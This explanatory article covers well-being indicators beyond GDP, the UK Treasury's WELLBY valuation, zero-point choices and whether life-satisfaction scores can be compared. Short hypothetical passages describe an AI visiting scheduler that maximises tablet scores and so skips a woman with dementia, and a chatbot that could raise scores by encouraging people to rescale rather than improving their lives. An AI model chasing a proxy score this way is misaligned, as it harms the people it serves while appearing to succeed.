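# Societal well-being indicators as targets for AI systems that serve populations

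## Why measure well-being as well as output, and what would it mean to aim AI at it?

Societal well-being indicators are statistics that describe how well a population lives, such as how long people live, how healthy they are, how safe their streets are, how lonely they feel, and how satisfied they are with their lives. Statistical offices publish them alongside gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's economic output, and some governments consult them when comparing policies. They also now come up in discussions of artificial intelligence. A system that decides who gets a public service, or what millions of people see on their phones, needs an objective, and a published measure of how people are doing is an obvious candidate. Whether any existing measure would be suitable depends on how statisticians construct it and how well it still reflects people's lives once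 an AI system tries to raise it.

### What GDP counts and what it leaves out

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up household consumption, private investment, public expenditure, and exports minus imports, with a correction for changes in inventories. They can also add up the incomes that production generates, such as wages, profits, rents and interest. Both methods rely on payments, so they leave out most unpaid work. For example, GDP counts an hour that a paid care worker spends with a widower, but not the same visit made by his daughter for free.

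GDP is also the same whether a gain goes to the richest households or the poorest. It includes the full value of timber from a cleared forest, with no deduction for the loss of the forest. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, adds a newer omission, which is much of the value of free online services. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026), Nora Lustig, one of the group's two chairs, listed others, including health, education and peace.

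Rising output often goes with better lives, since it pays for hospitals and schools, but in the years before the 2011 uprising, Egyptians rated their lives lower even as income per head grew. The polling company Gallup asked them to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average answer fell from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010. Gallup also classes people as "thriving" if they put their present life at 7 or higher and expect to reach 8 or higher in five years. *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* (Clifton and Morales) reports that the thriving share of Egyptians fell by 17 percentage points between 2005 and 2010, to 12%, a drop too large for sampling error to explain.

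Most of the usual development statistics also looked good. Across the region, extreme poverty was low and mostly falling, school enrolment had risen, and fewer mothers and children were dying. Arampatzi and colleagues attribute what went wrong to problems that were harder to see in such figures. Governments had long offered cheap food, free services and public jobs in return for political support, and they could no longer afford to. Schooling was free, but teachers were often absent and families ended up paying for private lessons. When food prices rose, households spent more, which can count as progress in a statistic based on spending.

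Arampatzi and colleagues found only associations in survey data, and they allow that expectations may have risen. A young person with a better education than her parents may rate the same life lower than they would have. Some objective figures were also bad, and unemployment in the region was the highest in the developing world. Still, the ratings showed discontent that officials tended to dismiss. In the World Bank's *Did data miss Arab uprisings*, a Gallup researcher who briefed ministers across the region in the three years before the uprisings recalls that almost all of them found the ratings interesting and then asked for "real metrics".

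### The criticism from Kuznets to the United Nations

The economist Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official American estimates of national income, GDP's forerunner, warned against reading them as a measure of well-being. In 1932 the US Senate called for a report on national income at the urging of Senator Robert La Follette. La Follette thought that federal spending could end the Depression, but the government had too little information to decide where the money should go, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). Kuznets took charge of the study and was responsible for the text of the resulting report, the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

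Kuznets deliberately left out unpaid work within families because he was measuring "the specifically business life of the nation". *GDP*, from Policy Research in Macroeconomics, reprints his warnings. He wrote that it was a mistake to infer from a 30% fall in national income that the nation's welfare had fallen by the same amount. He also warned that a single figure leads readers to credit what it measures with a precision and simplicity it may not have. That second warning applies to any indicator, including those people have since proposed to supplement GDP.

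Later critics had better data. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that nations do not become happier as they grow richer, which other economists still dispute. Since 1990 the UN's Human Development Index has measured health and education alongside income. In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi called on statisticians to shift their emphasis "from measuring economic production to measuring people's well-being", and to assess whether that well-being could last.

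Stiglitz also sat on the UN expert group, which the Secretary-General appointed in 2025 after member states asked for indicators to complement GDP. The group's May 2026 report offers 31 indicators but no agreed headline number, and governments are now working towards a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2026). The group noted that AI could bring much faster productivity growth and, at the same time, mass unemployment and new weapons. It therefore called it "myopic" to judge AI's merit by its contribution to GDP alone.

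### Kinds of indicator

Some well-being indicators come from surveys that ask people how they rate their lives and how they feel. These measure subjective well-being, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, divides into three parts in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025): life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings and moods), and eudaimonia (which includes the sense that what one does is worthwhile). The most common question asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Close to 90% of OECD member states now ask it in nationally representative household surveys.

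Objective indicators, such as life expectancy and the homicide rate, do not depend on how people say they feel. The UN group pairs the homicide rate with the share of people who feel safe walking alone near home after dark. The two measures need not agree. A district can have few murders but many frightened residents, and their fear is a loss even if the risk is small, because frightened people stay indoors. Conversely, residents who feel safe may be unaware of a danger that the crime figures would reveal.

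Objective indicators can also diverge from GDP. US output grew through the 2010s, but life expectancy rose by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019, according to *The US life expectancy rebound*. It then fell to 76.4 years in 2021, during the pandemic, and reached a record 79.0 in 2024.

Indicators also differ in who weighs the parts of a life against each other. With a single scale, such as life satisfaction, the respondents do. A woman with good health and no friends has to settle on one number, but she doesn't have to explain how she chose it. With a composite index, the designers decide how much weight each indicator gets. If a town scores 80 out of 100 on health and 40 on security, equal weights give 60, while a weight of three quarters on health gives 70. The Human Development Index uses equal weights, while Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index combines 33 indicators under a more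 elaborate scheme.

A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them, so the town's 80 and 40 both stay visible. But if health improves next year and security worsens, the dashboard doesn't show whether the town is better off. Whoever acts on it has to decide, which for a minister is ordinary political judgement. A computer program choosing between two actions needs some rule for trading one indicator against another, and if no one writes the rule down, the program's behaviour will still imply one.

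### Two groups of AI systems

Measures of societal well-being are relevant to AI systems whose decisions affect whole populations. Some of these systems work for governments, where they allocate services such as housing, care or inspections, or advise officials by forecasting what each policy option would do. Others belong to companies and rank the posts and videos that very large numbers of users see, or converse with those users. Unlike a city's allocation system, a ranking system or chatbot may have no explicit public purpose, yet a small change in its objective can alter how a great many people spend their evenings. GDP also measures much of the good and harm these company services do poorly, because users often pay nothing for them.

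### Monitoring, appraisal and optimisation

An indicator can serve either group of systems in several ways. *Measuring subjective well-being for public policy*, a 2011 paper by the economists Paul Dolan, Richard Layard and Robert Metcalfe for Britain's Office for National Statistics, lists three uses for any measure of well-being: monitoring progress, informing policy design, and appraising policies. AI makes it necessary to add a fourth, optimisation, in which a system itself searches for the actions that raise the indicator most and carries them out.

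An imaginary city has 10,000 residents over 75 who live alone, and enough staff for 400 hour-long home visits a week. An AI system draws up the visiting list. The city wants the visits to improve isolated people's lives and has chosen life satisfaction as its indicator.

If the city only monitors the indicator, the system allocates visits by some other rule, such as referrals from doctors, and once a year the city asks a random sample of 400 of these residents how satisfied they are with their lives. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the sample average has a standard error of 0.1 (2 divided by the square root of 400), so a fall from 6.8 to 6.3 is probably real. Officials then look for the cause, which may be unrelated to the visits, such as a cancelled bus route. If the most isolated people never answer the survey, the average will be too high, but the trend can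 still show whether satisfaction is rising or falling as long as the same people are missing every year.

In appraisal, officials use the indicator to compare options before they decide. *The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British government's manual on the subject, describes appraisal as estimating the social value of different options and selecting the one that offers the best value for money. Suppose the city's staff write three plans: keep the weekly hour for 400 people, give 1,600 people half an hour a fortnight, or spend the money on a lunch club with transport. The AI system forecasts how each would affect life satisfaction. Appraisal requires more of the indicator than monitoring does, because the city now needs to know what effect a visit has, and a trend cannot show that. People still make the choice. *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* (Greater London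 Authority) stresses that the manual neither sets policy objectives nor makes decisions. Councillors can reject the top-ranked plan if they see that it leaves out housebound people.

Under optimisation, the city gives the system the indicator as its goal and lets it choose each week's 400 names. The yearly survey comes too late and covers too few people to show whose life a visit improved. National statistics would be even slower. The UN group puts the average delay for several of its indicators at two to four years. So the city uses a proxy, a quick and measurable stand-in for the slow outcome. After each visit, the resident enters a score from 0 to 10 on a tablet, and the system learns which visits are followed by the largest gains.

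The system also has far more options than the councillors, who had three plans to read. The number of ways to pick 400 people out of 10,000 has more than 700 digits, and the system can try a new selection every week. A flaw in the indicator that made no difference among three sensible plans can now decide the outcome, because a search for high scores will also find allocations that score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a visit may calm a woman with advanced dementia for the whole afternoon, but it can never raise the recorded score because she cannot answer the question on the tablet. A system that maximises recorded scores will send the visitor to someone else, even though no one in the city decided that she should go without.

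A platform has the same three options. It could survey its users' life satisfaction every year and publish the average, compare two ranking rules in a trial before adopting one, or train the ranking system to raise users' answers directly. An indicator that is good enough for the yearly survey may be unfit for training, which requires a measure that is quick to collect, specific to each person, and still accurate when the system is searching for any way to raise it.

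That last requirement is the one indicators most often fail, because of the Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Once people or machines are under pressure to raise an indicator, it stops tracking what it measured. In the city, the average on the tablets could rise every month while the loneliest residents saw nobody.

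## How does a wellbeing-adjusted life year put a number on a policy?

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. If a befriending scheme moves a lonely man from 5 to 6 and he stays at 6 for a year, the scheme has produced one WELLBY. Gains of a tenth of a point for ten people over a year also add up to one WELLBY, as do gains of one point for two people over six months. The British government uses the unit to value benefits that nobody buys or sells, such as companionship.

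### The sum

To count the WELLBYs from a policy, analysts multiply the change in life satisfaction by the number of people and the number of years, and give later years slightly less weight:

WELLBYs = the sum, over every year t, of (people affected in year t × average change in their life satisfaction) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year people wait for it. The British government discounts most benefits at 3.5% a year. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains that two of those percentage points are included because people will probably be richer in future, and an extra pound matters less to richer people. An extra year of life does not matter less to them, so the rate for effects on health and life is only 1.5%. Analysts also use 1.5% for WELLBYs, which makes 100 WELLBYs ten years from now count as 86 today, compared with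 71 at 3.5%.

The change in life satisfaction is the hardest part to establish, because it is the difference between how people feel under the policy and how they would have felt without it. People often join a support group when they are at their lowest, and some of them would have recovered anyway. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) therefore treats randomised trials, and natural experiments where chance decided who was affected, as the most reliable evidence. It lists a gain of 0.7 points for people who go from moderate to mild loneliness, but notes that cause and effect are unclear. Loneliness may make people dissatisfied, but dissatisfied people may also withdraw from their friends.

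The sum also assumes that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everyone, which many researchers dispute.

### How the Treasury arrived at £13,000

Officials can compare two ways of doing the same thing by their cost per WELLBY, without deciding what a WELLBY is worth. HM Treasury gives an invented example of two support programmes for patients in deprived areas. The first costs £2,000 per person and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over the year, or about £3,200 per WELLBY. The second costs £550 and raises it by 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY, so it is better value.

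Comparing wellbeing gains with costs and benefits in pounds requires a monetary value for each WELLBY. The 2021 guidance recommends £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The two ends come from separate calculations.

The lower figure comes from the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that health economists use to compare treatments. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in a state no better than being dead counts as zero. The government already valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014, or £70,158 after adjusting for inflation and income growth up to 2019. To convert this into WELLBYs, officials needed the difference in life satisfaction between full health and a life no better than death. People without health problems give an average score of about 8, and officials assumed a score of 1 for a life no better than death. A QALY is then worth 7 WELLBYs, and dividing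 £70,158 by 7 gives £10,023 per WELLBY.

The upper figure comes from the effect of income on life satisfaction. An extra £1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so economists usually relate satisfaction to the logarithm of income, which means that a 1% rise adds the same amount at any income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated the coefficient at 1.96, so a 1% rise adds about 0.0196 points. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, 1% is about £307. If £307 buys 0.0196 points, a whole point costs £15,649 at the same rate:

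value of a WELLBY = income ÷ coefficient = £30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

The Treasury rounded the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint, £13,000. It applies the same price to everyone, rich or poor, for reasons of equity.

The evidence for the upper figure is thin. *Wellbeing discussion paper* (MacLennan and Stead, 2021), the background study for the guidance, reports that Fujiwara's estimate comes from an experiment with 282 usable respondents, who each made ten choices between two options. Other methods give very different values. Research on Swedish lottery winners put the coefficient between 0.35 and 0.50. At 0.35, one WELLBY would be worth about £80,000, more than the government's value for an entire year of life.

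MacLennan and Stead give several reasons not to rely on the lottery study. The prizes were over $100,000, while most policies make small differences to people's lives. The study also measured the long-run effects of a gain, and people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In support of the lower figure, they cite research in which losing about £9,000 reduced life satisfaction by one point for a year. But one of their criteria from the start was that the price should roughly agree with the values government already used for health and life. The £13,000 figure therefore partly reflects a decision to keep official values consistent, and MacLennan and Stead accept that it may be too low.

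### A loneliness programme and a bypass

Suppose a council is considering a loneliness programme and a bypass. All figures are in 2019 prices. The loneliness programme costs £1 million and introduces 1,000 people to local clubs. A trial has found that it raises participants' life satisfaction by an average of 0.3 points for two years. The first year gives 300 WELLBYs (1,000 × 0.3). The second gives another 300, which discounting reduces to 296. The total is 596 WELLBYs, at a cost of about £1,680 each. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the benefits are worth £7.7 million, so the benefit-cost ratio (the value of the benefits divided by the cost) is 7.7.

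The bypass costs £10 million and saves drivers time worth £1.2 million a year for 30 years, starting one year after the council pays for it. Discounted at the standard 3.5%, those savings are worth £22.1 million, or 2.2 times the cost. At £13,000 per WELLBY, they equal about 1,700 WELLBYs.

If the clubs lose their novelty and the loneliness programme's effect disappears after six months, the programme produces 150 WELLBYs (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5), worth £1.95 million, and ranks below the bypass.

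| | Cost | WELLBYs | Cost per WELLBY | Value of benefits | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness programme, effect lasts two years | £1m | 596 | £1,680 | £7.7m | 7.7 |
| Loneliness programme, effect lasts six months | £1m | 150 | £6,670 | £1.95m | 1.95 |
| Bypass | £10m | 1,700 (converted from pounds) | £5,890 | £22.1m | 2.2 |

How long the effect lasts therefore determines which project ranks first, and analysts often have little evidence on it. For loneliness, HM Treasury found no evidence on how long a change in life satisfaction lasts and assumes that people do not get used to it.

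The ranking also depends on the price assigned to a WELLBY. If the effect lasts six months, the loneliness programme has a ratio of 1.5 at £10,000 per WELLBY, the bottom of the official range, and 2.4 at £16,000, the top. Its ratio is lower than the bypass's at £10,000, equal at about £14,700 and higher at £16,000. At the £80,000 that the lottery study implies, the programme's ratio would be 12.

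The council could not have assessed the bypass by asking drivers how satisfied they are with their lives. Each driver saves a few minutes and has a slightly smaller chance of a crash, and neither is likely to change anyone's answer. HM Treasury cites small improvements in road safety as a benefit that life satisfaction surveys are unlikely to detect. A safer junction might prevent a death every five years without visibly changing the results of a survey of the whole town. Officials value such benefits in other ways, such as by what people would pay for a lower risk of dying.

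In the 2026 Green Book, HM Treasury allows officials to use benefit-cost ratios to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. It also tells them not to reject a project because its ratio is below some threshold. The council could therefore use the ratios to choose between two loneliness programmes, but would have to decide on other grounds whether to prioritise loneliness or traffic.

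### The case for the WELLBY and its use in England

The economists Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel are among the measure's main advocates. In *The WELLBY*, Frijters, Krekel and colleagues (2024) argue that it can direct spending towards whatever produces the most well-being for the money. They use a youth traineeship programme to show how officials could estimate a policy's effect before adopting it. They also describe "social value banks", collections of past evaluation results that officials can use in new forecasts. If one evaluation finds that volunteering raises life satisfaction by a certain amount, a council elsewhere can use that figure to plan its own volunteering scheme. Frijters, Krekel and colleagues would also use WELLBYs alongside GDP to measure a whole society's progress.

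The wellbeing-adjusted life year is attractive partly because it can value things that older methods miss. Economists usually value things without a market price by asking people what they would pay for them, or by looking at what people give up to get them. But few people could say what they would pay to trust their neighbours, and people are often wrong about what will make them satisfied. Life-satisfaction surveys avoid both problems because they record how people rate their lives after something has happened to them. MacLennan and Stead list loneliness, community relations, trust and resilience as areas where there is clear evidence of an effect on well-being but government had no monetary values to use.

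The two approaches can give different answers about the same event. Researchers working for the water company Anglian Water studied customers whose homes had flooded with sewage. HM Treasury reports that the WELLBY estimate of the harm was £145,220 per property, while a survey that asked customers about reducing the risk of such a flood gave £101,500. Either figure could be wrong, because people who have never had sewage in their kitchen may underestimate how bad it is, and the life-satisfaction estimate may include the effects of other differences between flooded households and the rest. WELLBYs also hardly capture the value that people place on things they never use, such as a distant forest that they are glad still exists.

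British departments have used the method on a large scale. OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* cites a 2022 government strategy for reducing regional inequality, which estimated that raising life satisfaction in the bottom quarter of places to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. The estimate covers only the value of reaching that goal, not whether any policy could achieve it or what the policy would cost.

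Social prescribing links health services with community activities, so that a doctor can refer a patient to a walking group as well as, or instead of, prescribing a drug. Green social prescribing uses activities in nature. A national programme in England offered it to people with mental ill-health between 2021 and 2023, and the environment department, Defra, commissioned an independent evaluation. Dayson, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing*, converted participants' gains in well-being into wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs) and compared their value with the programme's costs. They found a social return of between £2.38 and £5.90 for every pound spent.

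Even at the lower figure, the benefits were worth more than twice the cost. But Dayson and colleagues warn against using WELLBYs uncritically. The method worked well for cheap and mid-priced activities for people with mild to moderate needs. It worked less well for expensive, targeted support for people with severe mental illness, where they think clinical measures may be more suitable.

Expensive support is harder to justify partly because it has to raise life satisfaction by more. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a gardening group that costs £500 per person is worth its cost if it raises life satisfaction by 0.04 points for a year. Intensive support at £5,000 per person has to raise it by almost 0.4 points. Suppose that support keeps a woman with psychosis out of hospital, but she rates her life satisfaction at 3 both before and after. A clinician would consider this an important success, but it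 would add no WELLBYs. If officials then ranked services by cost per WELLBY, money would move from her to people who are less ill and cheaper to help.

### Which score is no better than being dead?

The examples so far have been about improving people's lives. Frijters and Krekel (2025), in *WELLBY*, present the unit as a measure of both the quality and the length of life, so it should also be able to value a policy that keeps people alive. Analysts need a zero point to do this, which is the life-satisfaction score at which living another year is no better than being dead. The value of an extra year is the person's score minus the zero point. An extra year at a score of 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs if the zero point is 0, but only 5 if it is 2.

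The choice of zero point can change which policy wins. Suppose a town can afford either defibrillators or a visiting scheme. The defibrillators would save one person, who would live for ten more years at a life satisfaction of 7. The visits would raise the life satisfaction of 100 people by 0.6 points for one year, which is 60 WELLBYs wherever the zero point lies. Without discounting, the defibrillators produce 70 WELLBYs if the zero point is 0, so the town should buy them. If the zero point is 1, they produce 60, which ties with the visits. If it is 2, they produce 50, so the town should fund the visits and let the person die.

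The zero point has an even larger effect for people with low scores. A year of life at a score of 3 is worth 3 WELLBYs with a zero point of 0 and 1 WELLBY with a zero point of 2. If analysts set the zero point at 4, the year is worth minus 1, and saving that person's life counts as a loss, even if she very much wants to live.

There is little evidence on where the zero point should be. When researchers asked a small group of people in the UK, they put it at around 2 and found the lowest scores hard to imagine. HM Treasury thought 2 was probably too high, because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than die by suicide, and it settled on 1. That argument is weak, because people who find their present life no better than nothing may still go on living for their children, out of religious belief or in the hope that things will improve. The comparison with suicide also doesn't show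 whether the zero point should be 1, 0.5 or 0.

The zero point has a limited role in British practice because officials use separate figures, including the QALY, to value lives saved and years of life gained. It still affects the monetary value of a WELLBY. With a zero point of 2, a QALY would equal 6 WELLBYs instead of 7, and the lower estimate would rise from £10,023 to £11,693. With a zero point of 0, it would fall to £8,770. A year in full health would be worth £70,158 in each case, so a higher zero point makes improving lives more valuable relative to saving them. If an AI system had to divide a budget between ambulances and home visits by counting WELLBYs, someone would have to choose the zero point, and that choice could affect whose lives the budget saved.

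### The WELLBY in the 2026 Green Book

The WELLBY remains part of official British guidance. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book defines it in the chapter on valuing costs and benefits, as one of several methods for valuing things without a reliable market price. HM Treasury gives no new figure for a WELLBY in that edition and refers officials to the supplementary guidance, so the recommended value is still the £13,000 from 2021, which analysts update for inflation and income growth.

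The Treasury's discounting rules may change. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a single rate of 3% for nearly all projects and an end to the separate 1.5% rate for health. Analysts would convert each year's health benefits into pounds before discounting them. If they also assumed that the value of health rises by about 2% a year, Freeman and Groom expect the results to stay much the same. Without such an increase, long-lasting gains in well-being would count for less than they do now. In its June progress report, *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), HM Treasury promised a formal response to the recommendations.

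The Treasury may also expand the list of things that officials can price. The government website Contracts Finder (2026) lists a £75,300 contract, running from January to March 2026, for research to establish money values for a set of social and community benefits. Other countries have shown less interest in the WELLBY. One member of the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of researchers who regularly answer questions about well-being, found no mention of it by the statistical offices of Australia, India, China, France, Germany or the United States, although New Zealand does use it.

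On 23 June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the supplementary guidance on well-being. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, she replied that the new Green Book "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing", and went on to talk about investment outside London and the south-east (*Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The MP argued that expensive projects often do little for people's well-being while much cheaper ones can have a dramatic effect, and asked for a meeting. Reeves agreed that a minister would meet him and his colleagues to discuss improvements to the Green Book, but she did not commit to revising the well-being guidance. Her government has since left office.

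## Can people's life-satisfaction scores be compared and added up?

Counting WELLBYs means adding one person's points to another's, which makes sense only if every point represents the same amount of satisfaction. The steps on the scale have to be equal. Different people have to use the scale in the same way, so that two people who both answer 6 are equally satisfied. Each person also has to use it consistently over time, so that her 6 today means what it meant ten years ago. Any of these assumptions can fail even when everyone answers honestly, and people have less reason to answer honestly if their answers decide what they get.

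### Are the steps equal?

*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that survey answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Someone who moves from 8 to 9 has become more satisfied, but the numbers don't show by how much. The table compares two invented districts, first with all steps on the scale equal and then with each step above 8 three times as large as the rest, so that a 9 counts as 11.

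| | Residents' answers | Average with equal steps | Average with longer steps above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | half answer 5, half answer 9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| South | half answer 7, half answer 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Nobody has changed an answer, but North has overtaken South. The reason is easier to see one step at a time:

South's lead = the sum, over every step, of length of the step × (share of South that has climbed it − share of North that has climbed it)

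Everyone in South has climbed the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7, but only half of North has. Half of North has also climbed the step from 8 to 9, which nobody in South has. If all steps are equal, South leads by 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the step from 8 to 9 is three times as long as the others, South's lead becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, which puts North ahead. If South had been ahead or level at every step, changing the lengths of the steps could not have put North ahead.

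Some statistical methods do not assume equal steps between answers. The ordered probit, for example, treats each answer as a range on a hidden bell curve of happiness. Fabian et al. (2024) describe an influential 2004 study, co-written by Frijters, in which it made little difference whether researchers assumed equal steps or only an order. But using a bell curve also means making an assumption about distances. Unless two groups have exactly the same spread, their curves cross, because the group with the wider spread has more very happy people and more very unhappy ones. Stretching the top of the scale then raises that group's average relative to the other's, and stretching the bottom lowers it. Bond and Lang checked nine well-known areas of happiness research, and in all nine the data failed their conditions for ranking groups. In a Purdue University news release reprinted by Medical Xpress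 (2019), Lang said he would rather supplement GDP with indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage.

Some comparisons avoid the problem. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) notes that stretching the scale never changes which group has the higher median or the larger share of people above a given score. But neither statistic can replace the sum. If a programme lifts the most miserable tenth of a town from 2 to 4, neither the median nor the share of people scoring 5 or more changes.

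### How uneven are the steps in practice?

Some reversals are mathematically possible but would require people to use the scale in a way that nobody does. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) showed in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* that a reversal also requires an effect that differs along the scale. Marriage, for example, would have to move some people up past one score and others down past another. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they were interested in.

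Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, quantify how extreme the stretching has to be. Their index is the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to answer the life-satisfaction question and then use sliders to space the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, showing how they had understood them. The average index was about 0.17. Around 36% of the respondents who passed the checks wanted the steps to be exactly equal, and very few had an index above 0.5.

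The stretched scale in the table has an index of 0.19, hardly more uneven than the average respondent's scale. In the table, though, everyone has the same distortion, while Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the uneven steps fall in different places for different people, with little pattern. Some of these distortions should therefore cancel out in a large group.

They then reanalysed 73 economics papers containing 28,522 estimates of how something affects well-being. If any stretching is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise satisfaction appears to lower it. With the ordinary amount of unevenness, 25% can, and most of those were already weak results. Ordinary unevenness could reverse almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance).

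Estimates of the sizes of effects are much less reliable, and a WELLBY calculation depends on them. Using data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone on the median income of $54,000, the estimate was about $226,000 a year if the steps between scores are equal. If the steps are unequal to an ordinary degree, it ranged from $186,000 to $312,000. The Treasury's upper value for a WELLBY also depends on the measured effect of income, so unequal steps make that value less certain too.

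People's later behaviour provides separate evidence that the steps between scores are roughly equal. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compared the satisfaction scores of tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia with what they did next. People who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. A single score also predicted behaviour better than a set of social and economic facts about the person.

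If each extra point lowers the risk of quitting by about the same amount, the simplest explanation is that the points are about the same size. Other explanations are possible, because changing jobs is hard and a mildly unhappy worker may stay until things get much worse. The scores also measured satisfaction with parts of life, such as work, rather than life as a whole, and all three countries are rich. In INET Oxford's *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser said they did not know whether the results would hold in low- and middle-income countries. Still, the findings would be hard to explain if people chose their numbers arbitrarily.

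### Is one person's 6 another person's 6?

Kaiser and Oswald's straight line describes averages, so it could appear even if some people habitually give high numbers and others low ones. To measure such habits, researchers need questions to which everyone should give the same answer. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call these calibration questions. They wrote 18 and asked people to answer each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine asked about images, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine described a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, and asked respondents to rate it as if it were their own. The main sample was 3,358 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

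Suppose that Anna rates the darkness of three circles at 30, 50 and 70, and Brian rates the same circles at 45, 60 and 75. A simple formula turns her numbers into his:

Brian's rating = 22.5 + 0.75 × Anna's rating

Benjamin and colleagues call the two parts a shifter, which moves all of a person's ratings up or down, and a stretcher, which determines how much of the scale the person uses. If Brian uses the scale for his life as he does for circles, his life satisfaction of 60 is equivalent to Anna's 50. Their ratings hardly differ near the top of the scale and match exactly at 90. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar pattern between groups. People in full-time work gave higher ratings than everyone else to things near the bottom of the scale, but not to things near the top.

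This pattern helps explain why correcting for scale use matters for some questions and not others. The average life-satisfaction score was near 70, where groups used the scale in much the same way, and the correction barely changed the estimated effects of income, marriage, unemployment and other characteristics. The average score for freedom from anxiety was around 55, where groups' use of the scale differed more, and the correction changed several estimates.

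The correction changed estimated inequality in well-being far more. The variance of people's scores fell by more than half, although about four fifths of that fall came from removing random error and only a fifth from adjusting for differences in how people use the scale. A city that used raw scores to measure the gap between its most and least satisfied residents would greatly overstate it.

Benjamin and colleagues tested the correction on height, which they could check. They asked people to rate their height on the 0 to 100 scale and also to give it in feet and inches. The coefficient linking the two answers was 0.49 before correction and 0.85 after it, where 1 would be a perfect match. But rating a circle is different from rating a life, and only about three fifths of the differences in scale use applied across all kinds of question. The rest were specific to a topic, so the correction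 cannot remove them. Situations described in words are closer to the topic of well-being, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives and so rate different things.

Some people also use only a few round values on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. If researchers ignore this habit, education can seem to add little to life satisfaction or even reduce it, and they underestimate the effect of income. That underestimate would make the Treasury's upper figure for a WELLBY too high.

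### Does the scale change over time?

People judge their lives against other lives they can imagine, and the lives they choose for comparison can change. A man who has spent a month in hospital may start comparing himself with the other patients and answer 7, as he did before he fell ill. Researchers call this change in what the numbers mean rescaling, though the public policy researcher Mark Fabian prefers "scale norming". Fabian argues that people sometimes do it on purpose, for example by practising gratitude for not being ill (reported in Harrison, 2025, *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*). A chatbot that encouraged this habit could raise scores without improving anyone's circumstances. Harrison cites studies comparing people's memories with their earlier answers, which suggest that rescaling affects around 10% of respondents.

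Rescaling could explain the Easterlin paradox. Within a country, richer people report higher satisfaction than poorer people, and richer countries have higher average scores than poorer countries, yet in many countries the average score has stayed almost flat through decades of economic growth. Easterlin's own explanation, often called the hedonic treadmill, is that expectations rise with incomes, so people are no more satisfied than before. Under rescaling, people are more satisfied but give the same level of satisfaction a lower score than they used to.

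Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to recover the hidden trend by using people's ratings of their own past. Suppose a woman answers 7 in 2020 and 7 again in 2025, but in 2025 she rates her life in 2020 at only 6. If she remembers correctly, the life she used to call a 7 is a 6 on the scale she uses now. There are two simple ways to convert her latest answer back to the 2020 scale:

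- If the whole scale has shifted by one point, her life in 2025 is 7 + (7 − 6) = 8.
- If the bottom has stayed in place and the scale has stretched, it is 7 × 7 ÷ 6 = 8.2.

Easterlin would read the same three answers differently. On his reading, the respondent remembers that she earned less in 2020, judges that income by what she expects today, and wrongly concludes that she was less satisfied then. Prati and Senik accept that the survey data cannot show which account is right, and that both may be partly true.

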